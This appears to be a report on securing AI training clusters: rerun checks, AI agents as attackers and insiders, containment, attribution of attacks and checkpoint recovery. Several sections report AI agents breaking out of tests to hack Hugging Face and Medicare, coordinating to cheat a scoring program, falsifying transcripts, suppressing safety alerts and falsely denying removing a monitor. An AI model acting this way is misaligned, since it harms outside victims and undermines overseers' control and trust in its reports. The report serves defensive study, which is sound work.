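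The comparison also requires arithmetic that gives exactly the same answer both times. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can matter. In the 16-bit format described above, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 2,048 unchanged, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Thousands of GPUs may add their numbers in a different order each time, so a rerun can differ from the original even if nobody tampered with either run.

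Salpekar and colleagues describe Meta's partial solution, a test that trains on one server with the same data each time, switches off some optimizations and forces the software to use repeatable methods. Engineers compare the checkpoints from several runs, and a server whose result differs is suspect. The test finds bad servers, but it doesn't recheck the original run, which spans thousands of servers. An operator that can't make the full run repeatable has to accept small differences between runs, and an attacker could hide small changes among them.

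The rerun must not share whatever caused the error. A second server with the same malware or the same chip flaw may reproduce the wrong answer. It is better to use machines on a separate network, with software that a different team built and, where possible, a different generation of accelerator. A different chip may round differently, though, so the operator can no longer expect the results to match exactly.

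Faulty hardware will cause far more mismatches than sabotage will, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove sabotage. Running the same step on several other machines helps narrow down the cause. If only one server gives the wrong answer, and keeps doing so when the data and code change, it is probably defective. If the error appears on many healthy servers but only with one version of the code, someone should find out who changed that code.

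## Autonomous AI agents as attackers and as insiders

A suspicious change to training code may come from an AI agent, since labs let agents write and run code on their systems. An agent that threatens a training cluster could be a human attacker's tool, could have strayed beyond an unrelated task, or could be working for the lab that uses the cluster, and its access differs in each case.

| Role of the agent | Access at the start | Who chooses the target | Best public evidence |
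|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of a human attacker | Whatever the attacker has, such as one stolen password | The attacker | Simulated attacks on undefended networks |
| Exceeds its task | A closed test environment with some tools | Nobody in advance | Real intrusions during tests in 2026 |
| Works inside the lab | Code, credentials and possibly the cluster | Nobody, or someone who has tampered with the model | Two agents that weakened safety monitoring |

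### Agents directed by a human attacker

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what an agent can do once an attacker gets it into a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

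A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference. An agent with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three or fewer of 10 attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system. This result matters more for a data center, whose pumps and switchgear depend on such systems. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

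Both simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run cluster should be. They had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for triggering alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gives it access, but can't say whether it would succeed against good defenses. AISI is building harder tests that include good defenses.

A human attacker gains a lot from running many copies of an agent. At a 30 percent success rate, ten independent attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts would take a person about 200 hours, whereas ten agents can work at the same time. The 97 percent figure is somewhat too high, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. More attempts are also more likely to be detected, so running many copies is most useful against a network that nobody is watching. If each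 attempt had a 20 percent chance of setting off an alarm, ten would set off at least one 89 percent of the time.

AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one full attempt would cost $1,000, the entire budget of an amateur at RAND's SL1, and ten would cost as much as an SL2 operation. RAND's levels may therefore understate the threat from a small group with good agents.

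### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents exceeding their task is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents had tools and a shared service for installing software, but OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. They reached it anyway and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

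Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 percent came from that unsolved group. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it.

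The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to a cluster and copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI acknowledges that the agents had shown they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. An attacker could have used the same access to do damage.

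The agents were also fast. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. A skilled human team might also complete some of these steps within hours, but could hardly pursue hundreds of approaches at once.

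Stopping the earlier agents didn't remove the material they had left in a shared store. On July 19, agents running on a different model found that material and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. After an incident like this, the operator has to clean out shared storage and replace credentials as well as stop the agents.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team observed some of the agents on the internet in May, and a security alert went off on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over the software service. The responders rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed two days later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on repeated warnings. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its new monitoring would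 have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The independent investigation had limits too. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact their report. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Still, the attempts are one more reason to keep copies of the logs where agents can't access them.

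### Other agents that exceeded their tasks

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents escaped tests and reached other organizations' systems. Cross also reports an AISI study in which agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. With 122 runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent. The rate would probably be different for agents doing ordinary work.

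In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout distinguishes agents that exploited flaws from those that used connections left open by mistake. Agents in the second group had instructions describing a simulation, but their network was connected to real companies.

In October, the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them started scanning Epoch AI's live website for passwords and restricted records. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy service in three hours and posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2. It said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI has not confirmed. The instruction never to give up makes the incident a poor guide to normal behavior, but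 a careless user could easily write something similar.

It is hard to tell how common such incidents are. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the claims are unproven and that the 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The totals probably measure different things, since an "incident" can be anything from a blocked request to a break-in.

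### Agents that work inside the lab

A lab's own AI agents may not need to break into its systems. Delaney and colleagues point out that models used internally often have access to training infrastructure, evaluation software and security controls. Labs also use their newest models before outsiders can test them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

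Delaney and colleagues sort the risk into means, motive and opportunity. Motive is the hardest to judge. A background check may reveal an employee's debts or grievances, but an agent has no personal life to investigate, so the lab has to infer its tendencies from its behavior. One method is to give the agent a staged opportunity to misbehave and observe what it does.

An agent can work around the clock on computing that the lab pays for. The lab may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. Approvals from two copies therefore provide much less protection than approvals from two people, just as two cooling systems with identical controllers can fail together.

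The closest public case came from OpenAI on October 20. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* describes two agents on internal coding tasks. One was told not to send Slack messages, interpreted this as including safety notifications, and suppressed them. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code and later falsely claimed it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Neither agent is known to have altered a training run, but an agent that disables alerts or monitors could make later sabotage much harder to detect.

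According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that agents inside labs could secretly start small unauthorized operations, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation. That is reassuring only if someone investigates, and OpenAI let its tests continue after the June alert. The draft SL5 standard doesn't yet include measures specific to AI insiders, although Thiergart and colleagues expect its defenses against states to address much of the same threat.

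### No known sabotage of a training cluster

As of mid-November 2026, no agent is publicly known to have sabotaged a training cluster. The nearest events took place in the OpenAI research environment that supported both training and tests. Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the shared software service on July 4. Later that month, an agent replaced a trusted piece of software in a cache with its own version, though OpenAI found no sign that any other job had used the replacement. On July 19, agents gained full administrator rights over a group of cloud machines. OpenAI doesn't report that any of these events stopped or corrupted a training run.

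OpenAI's response seems to have interrupted more training than the agents did. The company began fully rebuilding the compromised machines, and on July 25 it stopped all training of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. An intrusion can therefore disrupt a lab's training even if the intruder damages nothing.

Agents can also spoil a training run without attacking it. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this behavior became more common as the run continued. The model learned this unwanted behavior through a fault in the training setup, which is not sabotage in the usual sense.

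Speculation about AI attacks has gone well beyond the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that November outages at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan Chase were traced to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. After the outages, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible, though he said he was 98 percent certain they were not cyberattacks.

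The lack of a public case is only modest evidence that none has occurred, because labs have little reason to publicize one and subtle tampering is hard to find. OpenAI has invited Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, to look for signs of sabotage by OpenAI's models. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

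### Containing agents with ordinary security

Instructions can make agents less likely to attack, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI found that its usual product setup and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test that led to the July attack. A 100-fold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. The surrounding systems therefore have to stop agents that ignore their instructions, and most of the tools for this are already used to defend against people.

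Each agent should have its own credentials, which cover only its task and expire when the task ends. An agent that reads training logs, for example, doesn't need permission to delete checkpoints. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the software service, which made them harder to tell apart and gave them all the same access. Operators also have to find and cancel passwords that people have published by accident, since agents used such passwords in the July attack.

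Operators should block outbound traffic to any destination they have not approved. The rule has to cover indirect routes too, because an agent with no internet connection may be able to use a shared service that has one. OpenAI has since restricted such services and added a second, independent layer of network controls. Blocking traffic is somewhat inconvenient for researchers, because someone has to bring in approved software and data for them.

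Tests of an agent's dangerous abilities belong on a separate network that shares no accounts, storage or management software with the training cluster. If the agent escapes its test environment, it then finds nothing that leads to the cluster. A lab that can't separate the two completely could at least keep the credentials for the cluster's control plane out of the test network.

Rate limits on requests and commands have to apply to groups of agents as well as to individual agents. The 1,200 agents in July sent an average of fewer than 60 messages and files each over about five days, which would look harmless from a single agent. Together they sent about nine a minute. A limit on total traffic might also have kept the software service running on July 4.

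Destructive commands, such as deleting a checkpoint, installing firmware, shutting down cooling or switching off monitoring, should require a person's approval. The software that carries out the command has to enforce this, since an agent may misread an instruction to ask first. Approval works only for a short list of commands that agents rarely need. If 1,200 agents each requested one approval an hour, staff would receive a request every three seconds and would soon approve them without reading.

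Operators also need a way to shut agents down that doesn't depend on the affected system, because a stop command may not work if it is sent through software that an agent controls. In July, agents obtained administrator rights and read credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool. A reliable shutdown method could use a separate management network, accounts that no agent has ever had access to, or a physical switch, and staff should test it regularly.

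Detection is of little use unless people act on it quickly. California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes on September 20, but that the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A one-hour response could have interrupted the 13-hour advance through Hugging Face's systems, but it would be too slow to stop a command that deletes a checkpoint.

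Automatic shutdown is faster, but false alarms would stop the training run. For the lab that rents 50,000 accelerators, each lost hour would waste $150,000. It is usually better to cut off the agents' credentials and network access first and let the run continue while staff investigate. They can then stop the whole cluster if they find signs of tampering in the run itself.

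## Establishing who carried out an attack

An operator can often find out what an attack broke long before anyone can prove who was responsible. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, to a stated standard of proof. Investigators have to work out whether the damage was deliberate, which machine or weapon caused it, who operated that machine, and who ordered the attack. For example, they may be certain which ship cut a cable but not know whether anyone told the captain to do it.

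Small doubts about each answer add up. If investigators are 90 percent sure of each of the four, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole account is right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A government in that position has about a one in three chance of being wrong somewhere, even though no single step looks weak.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually can't |
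|---|---|---|
| Debris | The type of weapon, sometimes its factory and date | Who launched it, since states export and copy weapons |
| Ship tracks | Which ships were near a cable when it failed | Whether the crew meant to damage it |
| Fiber sensors and network alarms | When and where a cable failed | Who or what broke it |
| Malware | Tools and habits shared with earlier attacks | Who used the tools this time |
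| Access logs | Which account issued a command, and from where | Whether the account's owner issued it |
| Intelligence | Who gave the order | Proof for outsiders, since agencies rarely publish it |

These kinds of evidence are most useful together. A ship traveling at 10 knots covers about 300 meters a minute, so two ships 3 km apart on the same course cross a cable about ten minutes apart. Investigators can tell which ship was above the cable if its operator knows to the second when the fiber broke, but they may blame the wrong ship if the operator's clock is off by ten minutes.

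Attackers can also plant false clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had forged a hidden part of the file to match malware linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that this part didn't fit the rest of the program, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

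### How much proof is enough

The proof someone needs depends on what they plan to do with it. Let p be the probability that the attribution is right, G the good that acting on it would do if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong. Acting makes sense when pG is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

p > H / (G + H)

If canceling a suspicious account would waste $100 of an administrator's time when the suspicion is wrong and save $100,000 of work when it is right, a 0.1 percent chance that the suspicion is right is enough to justify canceling it. If striking the wrong state would do 19 times as much harm as striking the right one would do good, a strike is justified only if the probability that the target carried out the attack is at least 95 percent.

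| Purpose | What investigators must establish | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a system | How the attacker got in and whether any access remains | Reasonable suspicion |
| Accuse a state | That its officials did it, or that others acted on its instructions or under its control | No fixed standard; intelligence agencies state low, moderate or high confidence |
| Convict a person | What that person did, and with what intent or knowledge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, in a court with jurisdiction |
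| Justify armed retaliation | That the state was responsible for an armed attack | No agreed figure, but international judges have demanded strong evidence |

In April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Gulf, and four days later US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. The International Court of Justice did not rule on the case until 2003. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of mines aboard a captured Iranian ship, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence of Iran's responsibility. The court required much stronger evidence than the US government had required before attacking.

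Repairs can destroy the evidence a prosecutor would need. Reinstalling a server's firmware removes an intruder's code, but also the best proof of what the code did. Keeping a whole cluster idle as a crime scene would be very expensive for a lab losing $150,000 an hour. The lab could instead copy the disks and firmware of a few dozen affected servers, set aside any damaged parts, and repair the rest. It should agree on this with the police in advance.

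### Claimed attacks and uncertain targets

The Bahrain strike was easy to attribute because Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed it. They said they targeted the site because it hosted work for the US military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment on that. The Guards are part of the Iranian state, so their claim identifies both the drone's operator and the government behind it.

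The Guards' claim of responsibility is weaker evidence of what they were aiming at. AWS blamed the damage in Bahrain on a nearby explosion, so the Guards may have missed, or may have hit something else and taken credit for the damage. Later missile attacks on the same site make their claim about the target more believable. Their stated motive is also uncertain. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that classified government work stays in US-only facilities, though some contractor data may have been at the damaged sites.

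In Sasovo, it was clearer who had sent the drones than what they were meant to hit. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that Yandex blamed drones for the fire and that NASA's satellite maps placed a fire at the site shortly after 2 a.m. The Russian agency Interfax carried almost the same company statement but replaced the drone attack with "an incident", so someone who read only that version would not have known there had been an attack.

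The machine-tool plant that shares a site with Yandex's Sasovo data center supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. In *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, the Kyiv Independent said it was unclear whether the attackers wanted to hit the plant, the data center or both. Drones then hit two more Yandex data centers within three days, so Yandex was probably a target in Sasovo. The case is also a reason not to build a training cluster next to a weapons supplier, because the supplier's enemies may hit the cluster even if they have no interest in AI.

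### The Eagle S and Fitburg cases

Finland has prosecuted the crews of two ships that dragged their anchors across cables in the Gulf of Finland. Nobody seriously disputes which ships caused the damage, but the courts have had to decide whether it was an accident, who was to blame, and whether Finland could try the crews.

The tanker Eagle S damaged a power cable and four telecommunications cables on December 25, 2024. In October 2025, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges against its captain and two officers. According to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025), the court found that the anchor had dropped because its securing mechanism failed. The court treated the event as a navigation incident, which under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea could be prosecuted only by the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or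 by the officers' home countries.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned that ruling in August 2026. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* reports that the judges accepted that the anchor may have fallen by accident, but did not accept that what followed was accidental. When Finnish authorities contacted the ship, the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up. The ship then dragged its anchor for more than three hours and cut four more cables. The judges also held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland because the damage affected Finland.

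The ruling sends the case back to the District Court, but it isn't final. In late October, Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported a request for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. A new trial might not lead to punishment, since the three men have left Finland and are unlikely to return, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*.

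The evidence against the crew was stronger in the case of the cargo ship Fitburg, which damaged two cables on December 31, 2025. The anchor had been secure when the ship left St. Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked. Marks on the seabed led toward the Russian maritime boundary. The court concluded that someone had lowered the anchor in Russian waters, according to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*.

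Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered anyone to lower the anchor or that the boatswain had helped. The court convicted both men because they knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship continue. The boatswain did so for about two hours after the authorities first called. The court therefore did not have to establish who had lowered the anchor, or why, to send the two men to prison. The captain's lawyer plans to appeal, according to IceNews' *Telecommunications cable sabotage in Finland* (2026).

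Neither the Eagle S case nor the Fitburg case is good evidence that Russia ordered an attack. The Eagle S charges did not mention Russia, and before the Fitburg verdict, officials from several European countries told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic cable breaks were accidents. The Fitburg court's findings make it harder to believe that every break was an accident, but a crew can act deliberately without orders from a government.

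### Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems that had ended three days earlier. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company then discovered that its own agents were responsible.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems. The activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had yet connected the two. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found an outside storage account where agents had been leaving files. They preserved the files before removing them from public view, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files.

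OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and this time the two companies compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's software service and the same outside storage account. Together, the three matches made a coincidence unlikely. Stolen credentials alone would have been weaker evidence because intruders often share or sell them.

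The match came nine days after the intrusion began but only one day after the alert. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files in the storage account, they would have lost the clue that led them to Hugging Face.

Account names and network addresses could have misled an outside investigator into suspecting two customers of other companies. The storage account belonged to a user of one company's service, whose credentials had been exposed publicly. Agents had also relayed some of their traffic through an application that the other customer ran in a different company's cloud.

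Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its logs whether a person had ordered the attack. An agent that strays from its task and one that follows a criminal's instructions can leave the same traces on the victim's computers. Only the company running the agents has their instructions and transcripts. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible and described their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. Outside confirmation covers only part of this account because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

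### Why the Medicare breach took 83 days to report

On June 18 in the United States (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the government gave to parliament.

| Stage | Australian dates | Time taken |
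|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it only by reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government hadn't noticed it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

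OpenAI then waited about four weeks to tell the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). His remark suggests the company had been waiting until it knew more.

The warning went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw only on September 15, then told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. Attribution was easy in this case because OpenAI identified itself.

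### Identifiers, logs and reporting duties

An agent identifier would let the victim of an attack contact the agent's developer without waiting for anyone to admit responsibility. The developer could route all its agents' internet traffic through a gateway that adds a code to each request and signs it with a secret key. The website receiving the request would record the code, and its staff could send it to the developer, who could look up the model, the task and the person who started the task. The code need not reveal any of this to the public.

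The gateway has to add the code because an agent might leave it out. This would work best for agents like the one in the Medicare case, if they use the company's normal internet connection. It would work much less well for agents that find another way onto the internet or use someone else's computer, as they did in July. A human attacker running an agent on private hardware would have no reason to identify it.

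The developer's logs need protection from agents or insiders who want to change them. One method is to chain the entries' fingerprints together, as attestation does with firmware, so that changing or deleting an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside organization every hour, nobody at the company can secretly change the entries it covers. The method can't detect entries that were false when first written or actions that the system never recorded. METR found that agents had falsified entries in some transcripts, which is a reason to record network traffic separately from the agents' own accounts of their work.

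Missing records also weaken cases against people. The Maritime Executive reported that the Eagle S's voyage data recorder was not working and that, according to allegations in court, the ship's manager had told the captain to destroy communications. Investigators can treat a gap in the records as suspicious, but equipment also breaks on badly maintained ships.

A legal duty to report the breach within 72 hours of discovery would have cut only 26 days from the 83-day Medicare delay, because OpenAI would have had to write by August 15 instead of September 10. Saving most of the rest would have required monitoring that detected the breach as it happened. A reporting duty also requires the recipient to have a staffed contact point, so that urgent reports don't wait in a public inbox.

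OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and would welcome being required to, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the government announced plans to make reporting mandatory, but the deadline is still unclear.

### When attribution deters

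Attribution deters an attacker only if something unpleasant is likely to follow. Let a be the chance that investigators identify the attacker in time, b the chance that others believe them, and c the chance that they then impose a penalty. If the penalty would cost the attacker L and the attack is worth B, a calculating attacker holds back when:

a × b × c × L > B

If a = 0.8, b = 0.7 and c = 0.2, the expected penalty is only about 11 percent of L, so deterring an attack worth $10 million to the attacker would take a penalty of about $89 million. Perfect identification would lower this to about $71 million, while doubling the chance of a penalty would lower it to about $45 million. Better forensics therefore adds little deterrence when governments are unwilling to act on the results.

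The formula doesn't apply well to attackers who want to be known. The Revolutionary Guards claimed the Bahrain strike, and Berlin's Vulkangruppe published a statement about its arson. For such groups, publicity is part of the reward, though a prison sentence might still deter individual members.

Prosecuting quickly matters partly because suspects leave the country. The Eagle S officers had gone home long before the appeal ruling, but the Fitburg's captain and boatswain were still in Finland for the verdict, just over ten months after the damage. Their sentences may make other crews less willing to keep sailing with an anchor on the seabed, but do much less to deter anyone who might have ordered the anchor lowered, because the court did not identify such a person.

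An accusation is hardest to make credible when the best evidence is secret. A government can show intercepted messages to its allies, but a rival can still deny everything in public. Evidence that independent experts can examine, such as drone parts or ship tracks, helps persuade countries that don't trust the accuser. Such evidence matters especially where states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, because a mistaken accusation could provoke an attack on an innocent country.

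Punishing an AI agent makes little sense, because the attack may be the work of hundreds of short-lived copies of a model, which have no money or freedom to lose. Retraining the model or shutting it down may prevent another attack, but as a repair rather than a punishment. The people and companies that build and run agents can respond to penalties, so the law has to target them.

OpenAI has so far suffered little beyond embarrassment from the Medicare breach. Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government is considering a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Because penalties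 could tempt a company to hide an incident that nobody else has noticed, the plan is expected to give some protection to those that report promptly.

A state or company behind an attack could still claim that its agent had exceeded its instructions, and the victim would have no transcripts to prove otherwise. This defense would be weaker in court if operators were liable for the damage their agents do unless they could produce intact logs that support their account. That rule would do little against a state that refuses to hand over logs.

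## Recovery from checkpoints, copies and spare equipment

In an attack, a training cluster's operator can lose the computing done since the last good checkpoint, and also the machines, power and cooling needed to continue. The operator can make up the lost computing in minutes if a copy of the model survives, but replacing the equipment may take years.

### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating work after a failure. Let C be the time that training pauses for each save, T the time between saves and μ the average time between failures. A random failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it wipes out half an interval of work. The share of time wasted is roughly:

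C/T + T/(2μ)

Frequent saves make the first term large, and infrequent saves make the second one large. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the total is lowest when the two are equal. Solving for T gives the Young-Daly rule, named after two researchers who worked on the problem:

T = √(2Cμ)

The Llama 3 run failed about every 186 minutes. If each save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The run would then lose about 10 percent of its time, half to saving and half to redoing work lost in failures. Restarting would waste another 5 percent if it took ten minutes per failure. Daly's version of the rule, which *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) sets out, includes the time to set up a spare machine and reload the checkpoint. If those two steps took ten minutes in total, the best interval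 would be only half a minute longer.

The interval between saves does not have to be exact. If failures became twice as frequent and the operator kept saving every 19 minutes, the waste would rise to 15.6 percent, compared with 14.7 percent at the new best interval. Shortening the pause for each save helps much more than adjusting the interval. Many clusters do this by writing checkpoints in the background while training continues. If training paused for only five seconds per save, the best interval at the original failure rate would be under six minutes and the waste about 3 percent.

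To restart a job, the accelerators have to load a checkpoint and reconnect to each other. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which reconnecting 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a faster method that swaps in a replacement machine without restarting the whole job. In a test with 64 servers and simulated failures, it restored the run's progress in about 30 seconds. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds, plus the time to repeat lost work, which was about 82 minutes in one case. The faster method requires healthy replacement machines, so it's little help after a fire.

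In practice, the amount of work lost varies widely. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 GPUs, measured an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 interrupted runs. Some operators stopped a run shortly after a save and lost only three to six minutes, while some unexpected failures erased two to three hours of work.

*Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) notes that the average loss of half a checkpoint interval of work depends on failures being independent of the checkpoints. A saboteur who knew the schedule could strike just before a save, raising the loss from about 10 minutes to 19. An attacker who can delete the checkpoints or corrupt them unnoticed is a much more serious problem.

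### Copies that nobody can change

Protection against deletion requires at least one copy at another site, in storage where nobody, including administrators, can change or erase a file before a set date. dev.ua's *Silent client became a real killer* reports that a cyberattack in January 2024 erased two petabytes from virtual machines at Parkovy, a large Ukrainian data center. That equals about 140 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at the 14 terabytes each assumed earlier.

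A distant copy is usually older than the local one. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint over a 10 Gbit/s link takes about three hours. If the operator starts a new transfer every three hours, an attack just before one finishes leaves a copy that is nearly six hours old. The lab that rents 50,000 accelerators at $150,000 an hour would then have to repeat up to $900,000 of computing. The operator also has to encrypt the copy and store the key where it would survive the loss of the main site.

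Some countries have rules meant to keep data under national control. These rules make it hard to keep copies abroad, which can leave every copy within range of the same enemy. Ukrainian companies have backed up data on servers in the European Union, but Russia's data-localization rules limit this option for companies in Russia, according to Mint's summary of an analysis by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations.

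To recover from corruption that goes unnoticed, operators need old checkpoints as well as ones stored far away. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical tutorial, recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes, keeping the last three checkpoints and automatically deleting older ones. This is sensible for random breakdowns, but it preserves at most half an hour of history, and Meta's engineers needed several hours to several days to trace numerical errors that nobody was trying to hide.

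Keeping every 19-minute checkpoint for a week would take about 7.3 petabytes. The operator can cover a whole six-month run with less storage by keeping fewer of the older checkpoints, for example one an hour for the last day, one a day for the last month and one a week for the rest of the run. That comes to about 76 checkpoints, or 1.1 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $21,000 a month, which is less than the lab pays for nine minutes of accelerator time.

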